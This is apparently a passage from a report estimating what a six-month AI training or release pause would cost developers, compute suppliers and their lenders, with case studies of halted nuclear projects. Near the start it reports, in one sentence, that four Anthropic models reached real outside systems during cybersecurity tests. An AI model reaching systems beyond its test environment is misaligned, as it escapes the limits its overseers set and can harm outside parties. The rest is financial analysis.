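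Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Separately, four of its models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then suspended some of those tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

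None of these accounts mentions idle chips, missed payments, a dispute with a supplier or an interruption for customers. Anthropic was buying extra compute in the third quarter to meet demand. If any of its training delay fell in those months, it had a strong reason to use the chips for customers instead. But these halts are weak evidence about what would happen in a pause of six months or more, because they were short and partial and both companies had plenty of cash.

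### The cost of a six-month training pause

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the cost of a pause:

**cost = months × monthly committed spending × share of capacity idled × (1 − share recovered) + lost revenue**

The share of capacity idled is the fraction of the developer's compute that the paused work was using. The share recovered is the fraction of that compute's cost that the developer gets back by serving customers, subletting or avoiding other purchases.

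Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, an average of about $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $6.75 billion a month. The table applies the formula to a six-month pause in training during which sales of existing models continue.

| Input | High recovery | Low recovery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 6 months | Assumption |
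| Committed spending per month | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion | Disclosed total; assumes even payments, all for compute |
| Share of capacity idled | 50% | 50% | Assumption; training, research and internal use together took at least 66% of compute spending in early 2026 |
| Share recovered | 80% | 20% | Assumption |
| Cost of unused compute | $3.5 billion | $14.1 billion | Calculated |
| Lost revenue | None | $4.1 billion | Assumption: no loss, or 10% of revenue at October's rate |
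| **Total cost** | **$3.5 billion** | **$18.2 billion** | Calculated |

Anthropic's third-quarter purchases suggest that the recovery rate could be fairly high. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept buying $5 billion of short-term compute each quarter, it could use the freed chips instead and save $10 billion in six months. That saving alone is about 57% of the freed capacity's $17.7 billion cost. The low case is more likely if demand weakens or the freed chips are hard to adapt.

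Anthropic could afford either result. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, and closed a private share sale worth $26 billion. The combined $119.5 billion is more than the $107 billion first reported because the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares. Added to the September balance, this gives Anthropic about $250 billion, before subtracting fees and spending since September. The pause would cost between 1% and 7% of that. If it idled 66% of capacity and Anthropic recovered nothing, the cost would be about $27 billion, or 11%.

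Even these percentages overstate the effect on Anthropic's cash, because it would owe its suppliers the same $35 billion over six months if it kept training. The formula counts compute that Anthropic pays for but does not use, which makes up most of the low case. A pause would leave Anthropic with less cash than continuing to train only if the lost revenue exceeded the money recovered. In the high case, Anthropic would end the six months with about $14 billion more than if it had kept training, but without the model that training would have produced.

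At the roughly $116 billion a year that Anthropic owes from October 2027, the cost of unused compute in the low case would rise from $14.1 billion to about $23 billion.

If several AI developers paused at once, each would find fewer companies to rent its spare chips, so it would recover less money by subletting them than if it had paused alone. But each would also be less likely to lose customers to a rival's newer model.

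Outsiders can't make the same calculation for OpenAI, which has not published its minimum payments.

### Halting releases or withdrawing models

If Anthropic kept training but released nothing new for six months, little compute would go unused, because the company could serve existing models on the chips it had reserved for the new model. The cost would be lost growth.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If it would have kept rising by that amount every month, and a halt to releases stopped the growth completely, annualized revenue after six months would be $60 billion lower than otherwise. The average gap would be $30 billion a year, so Anthropic would lose about $15 billion in six months. That estimate is probably too high for the first months, since customers would still be finding new uses for the existing models. But the loss would continue after the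 halt ended, at $5 billion a month until Anthropic caught up.

Withdrawing every model from customers would be far more expensive. At October's rate, Anthropic would lose about $40 billion of revenue in six months and still owe suppliers $35 billion. Only the lost revenue counts toward the cost here, because adding the bill for the idle serving chips that would have earned it would count the same loss twice. Anthropic could pay its suppliers from its cash, but many customers can leave with little notice, and some would not come back.

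Withdrawing only the newest model would cost much less if customers were willing to use an older one. The developer can make this more likely by keeping older models running after it releases a new one, so that it can still offer them if it has to withdraw the new model.

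## Debt-financed data centers and their lenders

Many of the companies that rent compute to AI developers borrowed money to buy it, using the developers' promises to pay as collateral. The lenders lose nothing as long as a developer that pauses keeps paying its bills. But these companies also need new loans to replace old ones and keep building, and those loans become more expensive as soon as lenders doubt that the developer will keep growing.

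### How a promise to pay becomes collateral

In March 2025, OpenAI signed a contract to rent chips from CoreWeave. According to CoreWeave (2025), Morgan Stanley, the Japanese bank MUFG and other lenders agreed in July to lend up to $2.6 billion for the equipment. The borrowers are two special-purpose vehicles that CoreWeave owns, and CoreWeave transferred OpenAI's order to one of them. In loans of this kind, the lenders have a claim on nearly everything the vehicle owns, including the chips and the customer's contract. The customer's payments go into the vehicle's own account, from which the lenders are paid first, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

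CoreWeave uses *delayed-draw* loans, in which lenders commit a total at the start and pay it out in portions as the borrower buys equipment. The lenders can therefore stop funding equipment that the borrower has not yet bought. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) requires it to certify something about OpenAI's order before each new draw, but the public copy omits what CoreWeave must certify.

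The banks that arrange these loans sell much of the debt to other investors. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, have taken a large share. According to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and BlackRock were among the lenders of $7.5 billion to CoreWeave in 2024, and Blackstone's credit and insurance arm was the lead investor in an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026. CoreWeave announced that a $3.1 billion loan in May was the first of its type that banks sold widely enough for investors to trade it. Trading attracts more lenders, but a borrower that wants its loan terms relaxed may then have to persuade many investors it doesn't know.

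The terms depend heavily on the customer.

| Loan | Customer | Amount | Minimum debt-service coverage | CoreWeave's own liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | $2.6 billion | 1.40, from October 2027 | Guarantees one of the two borrowers |
| March 2026 | Meta | $8.5 billion | 1.15, from mid-2027 at the latest | Only for specified "bad acts" |
| May 2026 | Two undisclosed customers | $3.1 billion | 1.35, from autumn 2026 | Full guarantee |

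The March loan has the easiest terms because it is backed by contracts with Meta, a rich company. Those contracts are worth at least $19 billion (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal*, 2026). The loan's interest rate is 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark (CoreWeave, *Form 8-K Current Report*, 2026), while the May loan's is 4.5 points above the same benchmark (CoreWeave, *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026). In an older loan, the lenders reportedly finance 90% of the equipment for Microsoft's contracts but only 75% for OpenAI's (Cape Fear Advisors, *CoreWeave*, 2026). For every $1 billion of equipment, CoreWeave must therefore find $250 million elsewhere if the customer is OpenAI, compared with $100 million if it is Microsoft.

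### Leases and guarantees

Oracle rents many of the sites it is developing for OpenAI from landlords that borrowed to build them. Oracle also borrows money itself. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, about half of it in bonds, to build capacity for OpenAI and other customers. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe its landlords and bondholders.

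At one such site, the Jupiter campus in New Mexico, the landlord's side has borrowed $18 billion. In September, Oracle sent the builder a force majeure notice, seeking to defer its payments if the campus is not ready in 2028. Oracle said that such notices do not by themselves mean a project is late. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Financial Times report that the loans were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. At 90 cents, the lenders have a paper loss of $1.8 billion, although no customer has left the campus.

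A financially stronger company can lower the interest rate by promising to pay if the customer doesn't. Broadcom does this for Anthropic by backing most of the debt that a special-purpose vehicle takes on to buy chips, which it rents to Anthropic. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced a second, for $63 billion, in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

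Lenders with Broadcom's backing have little reason to worry about a pause at Anthropic, but junior lenders, whom the vehicle pays last, do not have that backing. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), which draws on documents obtained by the Financial Times, reports that junior lenders lent about $4.4 billion in the first deal at a yield of about 8.5%, while the senior debt paid 5.75%. Junior debt made up about 13% of that deal. It made up 30% of the second deal, or $18 billion of $60 billion, when banks were preparing it. A growing share of the debt therefore depends on Anthropic itself to pay.

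### A coverage example

Suppose a special-purpose vehicle buys $1.2 billion of chips for Alder, the invented developer. It borrows $960 million over five years at 8%, so it owes its lenders about $60 million a quarter. Alder has promised to pay $120 million a quarter, and the vehicle spends $30 million of that on electricity, the building and staff. Its *debt-service coverage ratio* is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due:

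**($120 million − $30 million) ÷ $60 million = 1.50**

If the loan requires a ratio of 1.40, as CoreWeave's loan for OpenAI will, Alder's payments can fall by only 5% before the vehicle breaks the covenant. At 1.15, as in the loan for Meta, they can fall by 17.5%. The vehicle has enough cash to pay its lenders unless the payments fall by more than 25%.

| During the pause | The vehicle collects per quarter | Cash after running costs | Coverage |
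|---|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps paying | $120 million | $90 million | 1.50 |
| Alder defers a fifth of its payments | $96 million | $66 million | 1.10 |
| Alder leaves, and a new customer pays 60% of the old price | $72 million | $42 million | 0.70 |

### If the developer keeps paying

The lenders' risk depends on whether Alder can and will pay, not on what it does with the chips. If Alder leaves the chips idle and the vehicle's running costs fall to $24 million, coverage rises to 1.60. A take-or-pay contract therefore protects the lenders through a pause of a few months, provided the developer has the cash.

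The contract protects lenders less well against the supplier's failures, because the customer owes money only for capacity the supplier makes available. Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI can end an order with CoreWeave after a 30-day force majeure delay and recover fees paid for services it has not received. Cape Fear Advisors lists late delivery, breach, amendment and expiry as the ways a customer contract can stop supporting a loan. The list does not include a developer's decision to stop training, although that decision may lead to breach, amendment or expiry.

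### If the developer renegotiates

A deferral that looks modest to the developer can break a covenant. In the example, Alder defers a fifth of its payments for six months. Coverage averages 1.30 over a year, but many of these covenants are tested over shorter periods. CoreWeave's loan for OpenAI uses the latest three months, and by that measure coverage falls to 1.10.

The same loan has a second test, which is already in force. It compares what CoreWeave's vehicles bill or receive over three months with the amount projected in a November 2025 financial model. The ratio must be at least 0.85, and a 20% deferral would lower it to 0.80. CoreWeave can cover the shortfall with its own money ($6 million a quarter in Alder's case), but since 28 October 2026 it can do so in no more than three months out of any four. During a six-month deferral, the ratio would fail four monthly tests in a row, so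 CoreWeave would need its lenders' agreement for the fourth.

It would probably need their agreement earlier than that. CoreWeave has promised not to let its vehicles accept a material change to the OpenAI contract that harms the lenders. Other changes that matter to the lenders require consent from Morgan Stanley and MUFG, as long as each still has more than half of its original share of the loan, and neither bank may refuse unreasonably. This is the clearest formal power that any of these lenders have over a pause. They can stop CoreWeave from charging OpenAI less while it isn't training models, although they cannot make it train one.

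According to Cape Fear Advisors, repayments on one CoreWeave loan stay the same when a customer shortens or reprices its contract, unless the lenders agree to lower them. If a developer negotiates a discount, CoreWeave has to cover the difference from other funds. A supplier with debts like these may sympathize with a safety pause but still be unable to ease the developer's contract terms.

The lenders would probably agree to a deferral for a price, because a default would leave them owning used chips instead of a loan that was still being paid. The developer might end up paying that price too.

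### If the developer stops paying or does not renew

If a customer stops paying altogether, the vehicle soon cannot pay its lenders. In CoreWeave's four newest loans, a breach serious enough to let either side end the contract triggers a *cash trap*, which keeps any money left in the vehicle for the lenders instead of passing it to CoreWeave. If the default continues, the lenders can demand full repayment and take the chips. They can also seek repayment from CoreWeave itself under most of the loans, but not under the one for Meta.

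How much they lose then depends on the price of used capacity. In the example, a new customer would have to pay 75% of Alder's price to cover the debt payments. CoreWeave told investors in November 2026 that rents for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter and that it could sell all its capacity at once, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Nvidia has also agreed to buy unsold CoreWeave capacity until April 2032, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why CoreWeave's troubles are rattling the AI boom*. These conditions would have limited the losses from a customer leaving in late 2026, unless the customer was as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose capacity could push the price down by itself.

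The covenants may be slow to reveal a default. The billing test in OpenAI's loan compares each bill with cash projected about a year later, which suggests OpenAI has about a year to pay. If OpenAI stopped paying, the bills alone could keep the ratio above 0.85 for a while.

A developer can also let its compute contract expire without breaching it. Most of CoreWeave's earlier loans end no later than the customer contracts behind them, so the lenders get their money back even if no customer renews. But a $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 runs for about five years and relies on shorter contracts, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised CoreWeave. If a developer paused training for a year and let such a contract expire, the lenders would depend on CoreWeave finding another customer. CoreWeave's landlords carry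 this risk for much longer, because their leases run for 12 to 15 years, while its long customer contracts run for four or five.

### Refinancing and new construction

CoreWeave constantly needs new credit. It had $25.15 billion of debt at the end of March 2026 (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026) and about $47 billion by November. *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of $66.2 billion, which includes leases. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's operating income was $207 million and its net interest expense was $846 million (CoreWeave, 2026). It must repay almost $11 billion of principal in 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors estimate that 43% to 62% of this is for debt other than the loans repaid from customer contracts.

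In October 2026, investors began to doubt that CoreWeave could keep borrowing. A chart of its bond yields spread on X on 13 October, and the next day CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% and Oracle's fell 8.8% (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*). Yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds reached about 16%, and insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $1.2 million a year. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that signed contracts more than covered the company's debts. No customer had defaulted. OpenAI had halted some training until 1 October, but reports attributed the sell-off to CoreWeave's borrowing.

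CoreWeave raised $14.5 billion in unsecured debt at the parent company in the first nine months of 2026, but in November it said it would issue no more through 2027 at the yields investors were then demanding. It could still borrow against its customers' credit. Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, reportedly backed by a Meta contract, while its own bonds due in 2031 yielded 17.9% on 25 November. CoreWeave also expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months from contracts customers had already signed.

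The switch makes CoreWeave's construction plans more sensitive to a pause. CoreWeave receives prepayments on future contracts only if customers sign those contracts, and a developer that has stopped training may delay signing. That delay can leave CoreWeave short of money to build, even if the developer honors every existing contract.

News about a developer's finances can have a similar effect. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, worried about paying for future compute if revenue grew too slowly, according to CNA. Oracle, which had already struggled to finance data centers linked to OpenAI, closed 4% lower that day and CoreWeave closed 5.8% lower, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*. The shares fell even though OpenAI had not missed a payment. Lenders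 and investors could react the same way to a long pause in releases, well before it affected any payments.

### Warnings about AI debt

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside funding, mostly debt. It warned that a fall in AI companies' share prices could lead to losses on this lending. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, put private credit funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion.

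The asset manager Carlyle estimated in October 2026 that private credit may have to finance roughly $1 trillion of AI compute, equal to more than half of the assets the industry manages. It advised lenders to set exposure limits before construction speeds up further, KSL reported. The research firm Gartner expects about 80% of neoclouds to shut down by 2030.

These warnings are about overbuilding and weak demand, not safety pauses. But many of the loans depend on the same few customers, so a pause by several developers at once could hurt lenders who thought they had spread their risk. If the pause lasted long enough to reduce revenue, lenders would struggle to distinguish it from the weak demand they already fear. However, according to CNA's explainer, CoreWeave's ties to large technology companies do not mean its failure would cause a wider financial crisis.

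### The developers' own debt and ratings

In mid-2026, Anthropic owed only $6.2 billion in its own name, all in convertible notes held by Amazon. In September, it increased its bank credit line from about $3 billion to $15 billion, and it can issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Its obligations are much larger under the leases and cloud contracts that other companies borrow against.

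A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. KBRA issued Anthropic's BB+ rating, just below investment grade, in June 2026 for the junior debt in the first Broadcom deal. The rating applies to Anthropic as a company, not to ordinary Anthropic bonds. According to 许, KBRA had no figures for free cash flow and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic could withstand a pause.

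The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, matter more because many insurers and pension funds are not allowed to buy debt below investment grade. In September, Rao's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that bankers were pressing for both companies to win investment-grade ratings quickly. By late October, Blackstone was telling investors that Anthropic might fall short of investment grade, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). After the listing, bond fund managers expected a rating one or two notches below investment grade, and junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals had traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026).

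Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said Anthropic has "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". A short training pause might not hurt Anthropic's credit rating, but a long halt to releases probably would, because the company can meet those obligations only if its revenue keeps growing.

The direct cost of a worse rating is small for a company of Anthropic's size. The interest rate on its credit line is half a percentage point higher at BBB-, the lowest investment grade, than at A. If Anthropic had borrowed the full $15 billion, the difference would cost it $75 million a year. If junior lenders asked for 10% instead of 8.5% on another $18 billion, the extra interest would be $270 million a year, which is less than Anthropic earned every two days in October.

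Losing access to credit would matter more. Anthropic's suppliers plan to borrow tens of billions of dollars for capacity that Anthropic has already agreed to rent, and if lenders refuse, that capacity may arrive late or not at all. This might not matter to Anthropic during a pause, but it would afterwards, when Anthropic wanted to resume training and a rival whose suppliers could still borrow had more chips. The banks behind Anthropic's own credit line can typically refuse a new loan if the company has broken the line's terms. A developer that expects to pause can reduce this risk by borrowing early and keeping the cash, but it then pays interest on money it may never need.

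## Suppliers that fund their own customers

Several companies that sell compute to OpenAI and Anthropic also own shares in them or have promised them money. Critics call this *circular financing* because the supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. In a few of these deals, the developer receives the money or shares only as it takes delivery of chips, so a pause that slowed deliveries would also delay the money or shares.

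### The loop in numbers

Suppose a chip maker called Birch pays Alder, the invented developer, $10 billion for a tenth of the company, which values Alder at $100 billion. Alder spends the $10 billion on Birch's chips, which cost Birch $4 billion to make, so Birch reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit. If investors value Birch at 20 times its annual profit and expect Alder to buy as much every year, Birch's market value rises by $120 billion. Alder grows with its new chips, its next investors value it at $200 billion, and the value of Birch's stake doubles to $20 billion.

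Birch got its own $10 billion back, so its cash has meanwhile fallen by the $4 billion it spent making the chips. Then Alder pauses and buys nothing for a year.

| Entry | While Alder buys | After a year without purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's annual revenue from Alder | $10 billion | Zero |
| Birch's annual profit from Alder | $6 billion | Zero |
| Birch's extra market value | $120 billion | About $114 billion if investors expect Alder to return, zero if they don't |
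| Birch's stake in Alder | $20 billion | $10 billion, if Alder's valuation falls back to $100 billion |
| Alder's chips | $10 billion at cost | Alder still has them, but they are a year older |

The missed sales cost Birch $6 billion, though it may avoid that loss if other customers want the chips. It loses far more if investors decide that Alder's orders are gone for good, so a supplier in this position has more reason to worry about how investors interpret a pause than about the missed sales.

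The gains on such stakes can be large. Cape Fear Advisors cites one quarter in which Amazon recorded an increase of $12.3 billion, mostly from its Anthropic shares.

### OpenAI's suppliers

Nvidia's first plan for OpenAI came close to this loop. In a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia proposed to invest $100 billion in ten instalments, while OpenAI would deploy up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and buy millions of Nvidia's chips, according to Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*. That averages $10 billion per gigawatt, so a pause in building would also have delayed OpenAI's funding. The companies never turned the letter into a contract. In early 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares without requiring OpenAI to buy its products, according to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как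 се измъкна* (2026).

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of a data center project for OpenAI in Ohio with up to $105 billion (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, 2026). An earlier version of the guarantee was worth $250 billion (Dina, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028. If OpenAI then paused and stopped paying for the site, Nvidia might have to cover part of the bill.

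AMD's deal with OpenAI shows most clearly how much money a developer could lose by slowing down. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply up to 6 gigawatts of chips and gave OpenAI a *warrant*, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrant *vests*, or becomes usable, in batches that depend on how many chips OpenAI buys and on AMD's share price, according to Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026). The last batch requires a share price of $600, which AMD first closed above on 21 September 2026, according to finanzen.at's *AMD Has Promised OpenAI and Meta Up to 320 Million Shares* (2026).

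At AMD's early November share price of about $540, the full warrant was worth roughly $86 billion, or two-thirds of what OpenAI had on its balance sheet in September. That averages more than $14 billion of shares for each of the 6 gigawatts, though the actual batches may be unequal. A pause would only delay the batches unless OpenAI missed a deadline or ended up buying fewer chips. OpenAI could also pause training without delaying them, as long as it kept buying chips and used them to serve customers.

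Most of those purchases are still to come. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said in November that AMD would give more guidance in 2027 on when OpenAI and Meta, which has a similar warrant, could meet the conditions, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. Later that month TensorWave, a small cloud company, announced 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for OpenAI, starting in 2027. It had 35 megawatts installed at the time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). Other suppliers have copied the arrangement, including the chip company Cerebras, which gave OpenAI warrants in connection with a $20 billion purchase commitment.

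Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI at the start and made the other $35 billion conditional, while OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and add $100 billion over eight years to an existing cloud contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*. The Information reported that the conditions might be a stock market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level. Reuters could not verify this at the time, according to Republic World's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment May Depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

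PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid in full by 31 July, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon did not explain why. It may have waived the reported conditions, or the actual conditions may have been different. OpenAI already has the money, so a pause can no longer delay the payment.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic alongside its November 2025 commitment to buy Microsoft's cloud capacity. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put the two companies' combined investment at more than $15 billion, including $10 billion from Nvidia. Reports of these investments mention no deployment milestones, but the purchase commitment would bind Anthropic during a pause.

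Amazon and Google, by contrast, have attached conditions to some of their money. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* says the $15 billion comes in $5 billion tranches, each of which requires Anthropic to meet a computing-capacity milestone. It puts the amount already invested at $13 billion, possibly because it leaves out the $5 billion that Amazon contributed to Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

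Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, paying $10 billion at once and making the other $30 billion depend on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). By October, $20 billion of the $40 billion was still unpaid. Google then bought $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed. That purchase counted toward the $40 billion and should leave $10 billion unpaid.

If Anthropic failed to meet the remaining conditions, it could therefore miss out on up to $25 billion, about a tenth of the roughly $250 billion it held after its listing. But it would keep the shares it would have issued in return, and could sell them to someone else.

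How a pause affects this funding depends largely on what the developer stops. If Anthropic halts training but keeps accepting Amazon's machines, it could still meet capacity milestones. If it asks Amazon to deliver later, as it might in a long pause, it could also delay a $5 billion tranche. Bloomberg describes Google's conditions only as performance targets. If those targets measure revenue, a halt to releases would matter more than a halt to training. The opposite would be true if they measure what the models can do.

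The $26 billion *private placement*, a sale of shares to selected buyers alongside the public offering, has no such conditions left. Seven technology companies paid the same $83 a share as the public, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron bought $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported in September that AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts toward that promise.

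Anthropic has this money and doesn't have to return it if it pauses, but the buyers now lose money if its share price falls. The shares they bought for $26 billion were worth almost $38 billion at the 3 December price.

### Inflated demand or vendor finance

Critics of circular deals complain that a supplier's sales look like evidence of demand when the supplier has paid for them itself, and that trouble at one company hurts the others involved. The April 2026 report that OpenAI had missed targets hit Oracle and CoreWeave. It also sent SoftBank's shares down more than 9% in Tokyo and AMD's and Broadcom's down more than 3%. Shares in Microsoft and Apple, which Hindustan Times described as less directly tied to OpenAI, rose.

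Defenders see these deals as ordinary *vendor finance*, in which a manufacturer helps a customer pay for its products because it expects the customer to do well. They judge such a deal by whether the customer has paying customers of its own, as Anthropic does. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times, and in the first nine months of 2026 it had $33.2 billion in revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure.

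Anthropic's suppliers also appear to be getting back more than their own money. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is about six times what Amazon has invested, and its commitment to Google is nearly four times Google's investment, so most of the money has to come from other sources.

The defense was weaker in early 2025, when Anthropic had only 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, compared with $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It could weaken again, because Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than its annualized revenue in October. The complaint about inflated demand applies better to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue.

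Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at TECHnalysis Research, thinks AMD's warrants played a role in some sales, but that pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more. If he is right, AMD could replace some of the orders it would lose in a pause.

### The telecom precedent

Around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to new telephone and internet carriers, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Many carriers failed before they had enough customers to repay the loans, and the manufacturers lost the money and the sales.

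The Winstar case shows how a supplier can press a customer to keep buying. Winstar, a wireless carrier, relied on Lucent for both equipment and loans, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. In *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), a US federal appeals court upheld an order that Lucent return about $188 million to Winstar's estate. The courts found that Lucent had used its power to make Winstar buy equipment it did not need, so that Lucent could report more revenue.

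Lucent had that power because Winstar needed Lucent's loans to survive, whereas Anthropic can survive without another tranche from Amazon or Google. OpenAI would be in a weaker position if its cash ran low, especially if other investors were already holding back.

Another difference is that telecom suppliers mostly lent money to their customers, while AI suppliers have mostly bought shares in theirs, and a shareholder cannot demand repayment when a developer pauses. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio and Broadcom's backing for Anthropic's chip leases are more like the telecom loans, because the supplier loses money if its customer stops paying.

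Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, argued in October 2025 that AI spending has stronger finances behind it and a clearer route to revenue than the dot-com boom had. She also warned that it was still unclear how long the equipment would remain useful, Observer reported. The equipment's useful life matters for a pause because chips lose value while a developer waits.

### Would suppliers resist a pause?

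Cloud companies with take-or-pay contracts may even gain from a short training pause, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a fee when they resell Claude. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. If Anthropic used its training chips to serve customers during the pause, its partners could earn more in fees.

Suppliers' shares in the developer give them a stronger reason to object to a pause. Amazon owns about 1.92 billion shares in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). At the 3 December price, those shares were worth roughly $231 billion. A 10% fall would cost Amazon $23 billion on paper, about as much as it receives from Anthropic's minimum payments in two years. Amazon also cannot sell quickly, because it has to hold the stock for six months to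 a year after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

Competition, however, gives some suppliers a reason to accept a pause. Google and Microsoft would lose less from a pause at Anthropic if Anthropic's customers switched to Google's and Microsoft's models. Google might therefore accept a pause that an ordinary shareholder would oppose, for reasons unrelated to safety. It could also use the pause to get ahead, making it harder for Anthropic to catch up.

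These partners hold mostly non-voting shares, and Amazon has no board seat or observer at Anthropic. Their power comes mainly from controlling scarce compute. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", so a supplier that opposed a pause could honor every contract and still give Anthropic the lowest priority for new capacity.

These companies have shown little sign of worrying about short pauses. The seven buyers went ahead with the placement even though Anthropic had disclosed its training delay in the prospectus. Google and AMD had made earlier promises, but the other five put in $13.5 billion. But they were all buying shares that many other investors wanted, so their purchases are weak evidence of how they would treat a developer whose growth had stopped.

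Chip makers have more to lose from a joint pause than from one developer pausing alone. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell OpenAI the chips that Anthropic does not buy. If both stopped ordering, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for far more chips while its stakes in both companies lost value.

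## Halted projects in other industries

No frontier developer has yet paused long enough to strain its contracts, so the best evidence on long halts comes from other industries. The five cases below differ in why work stopped and who paid for the halt.

| Case | Halted | Main reason | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington nuclear Projects 4 and 5 | 1981 | Cost | Mostly bondholders |
| Shoreham, New York | 1989 | Safety | Mostly electricity customers |
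| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | 2017 | Cost | Mostly electricity customers |
| German reactors | From 2011 | Safety | Owners, with some compensation from taxpayers |
| US gas purchase contracts | Early 1980s | Weak demand | Gas producers, pipelines and gas customers |

### Washington's nuclear bonds

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency formed by public utilities, began building five nuclear plants. Eighty-eight utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for the last two, Projects 4 and 5, agreeing to pay even if the plants were never finished. The agency sold $2.25 billion of bonds backed by those contracts.

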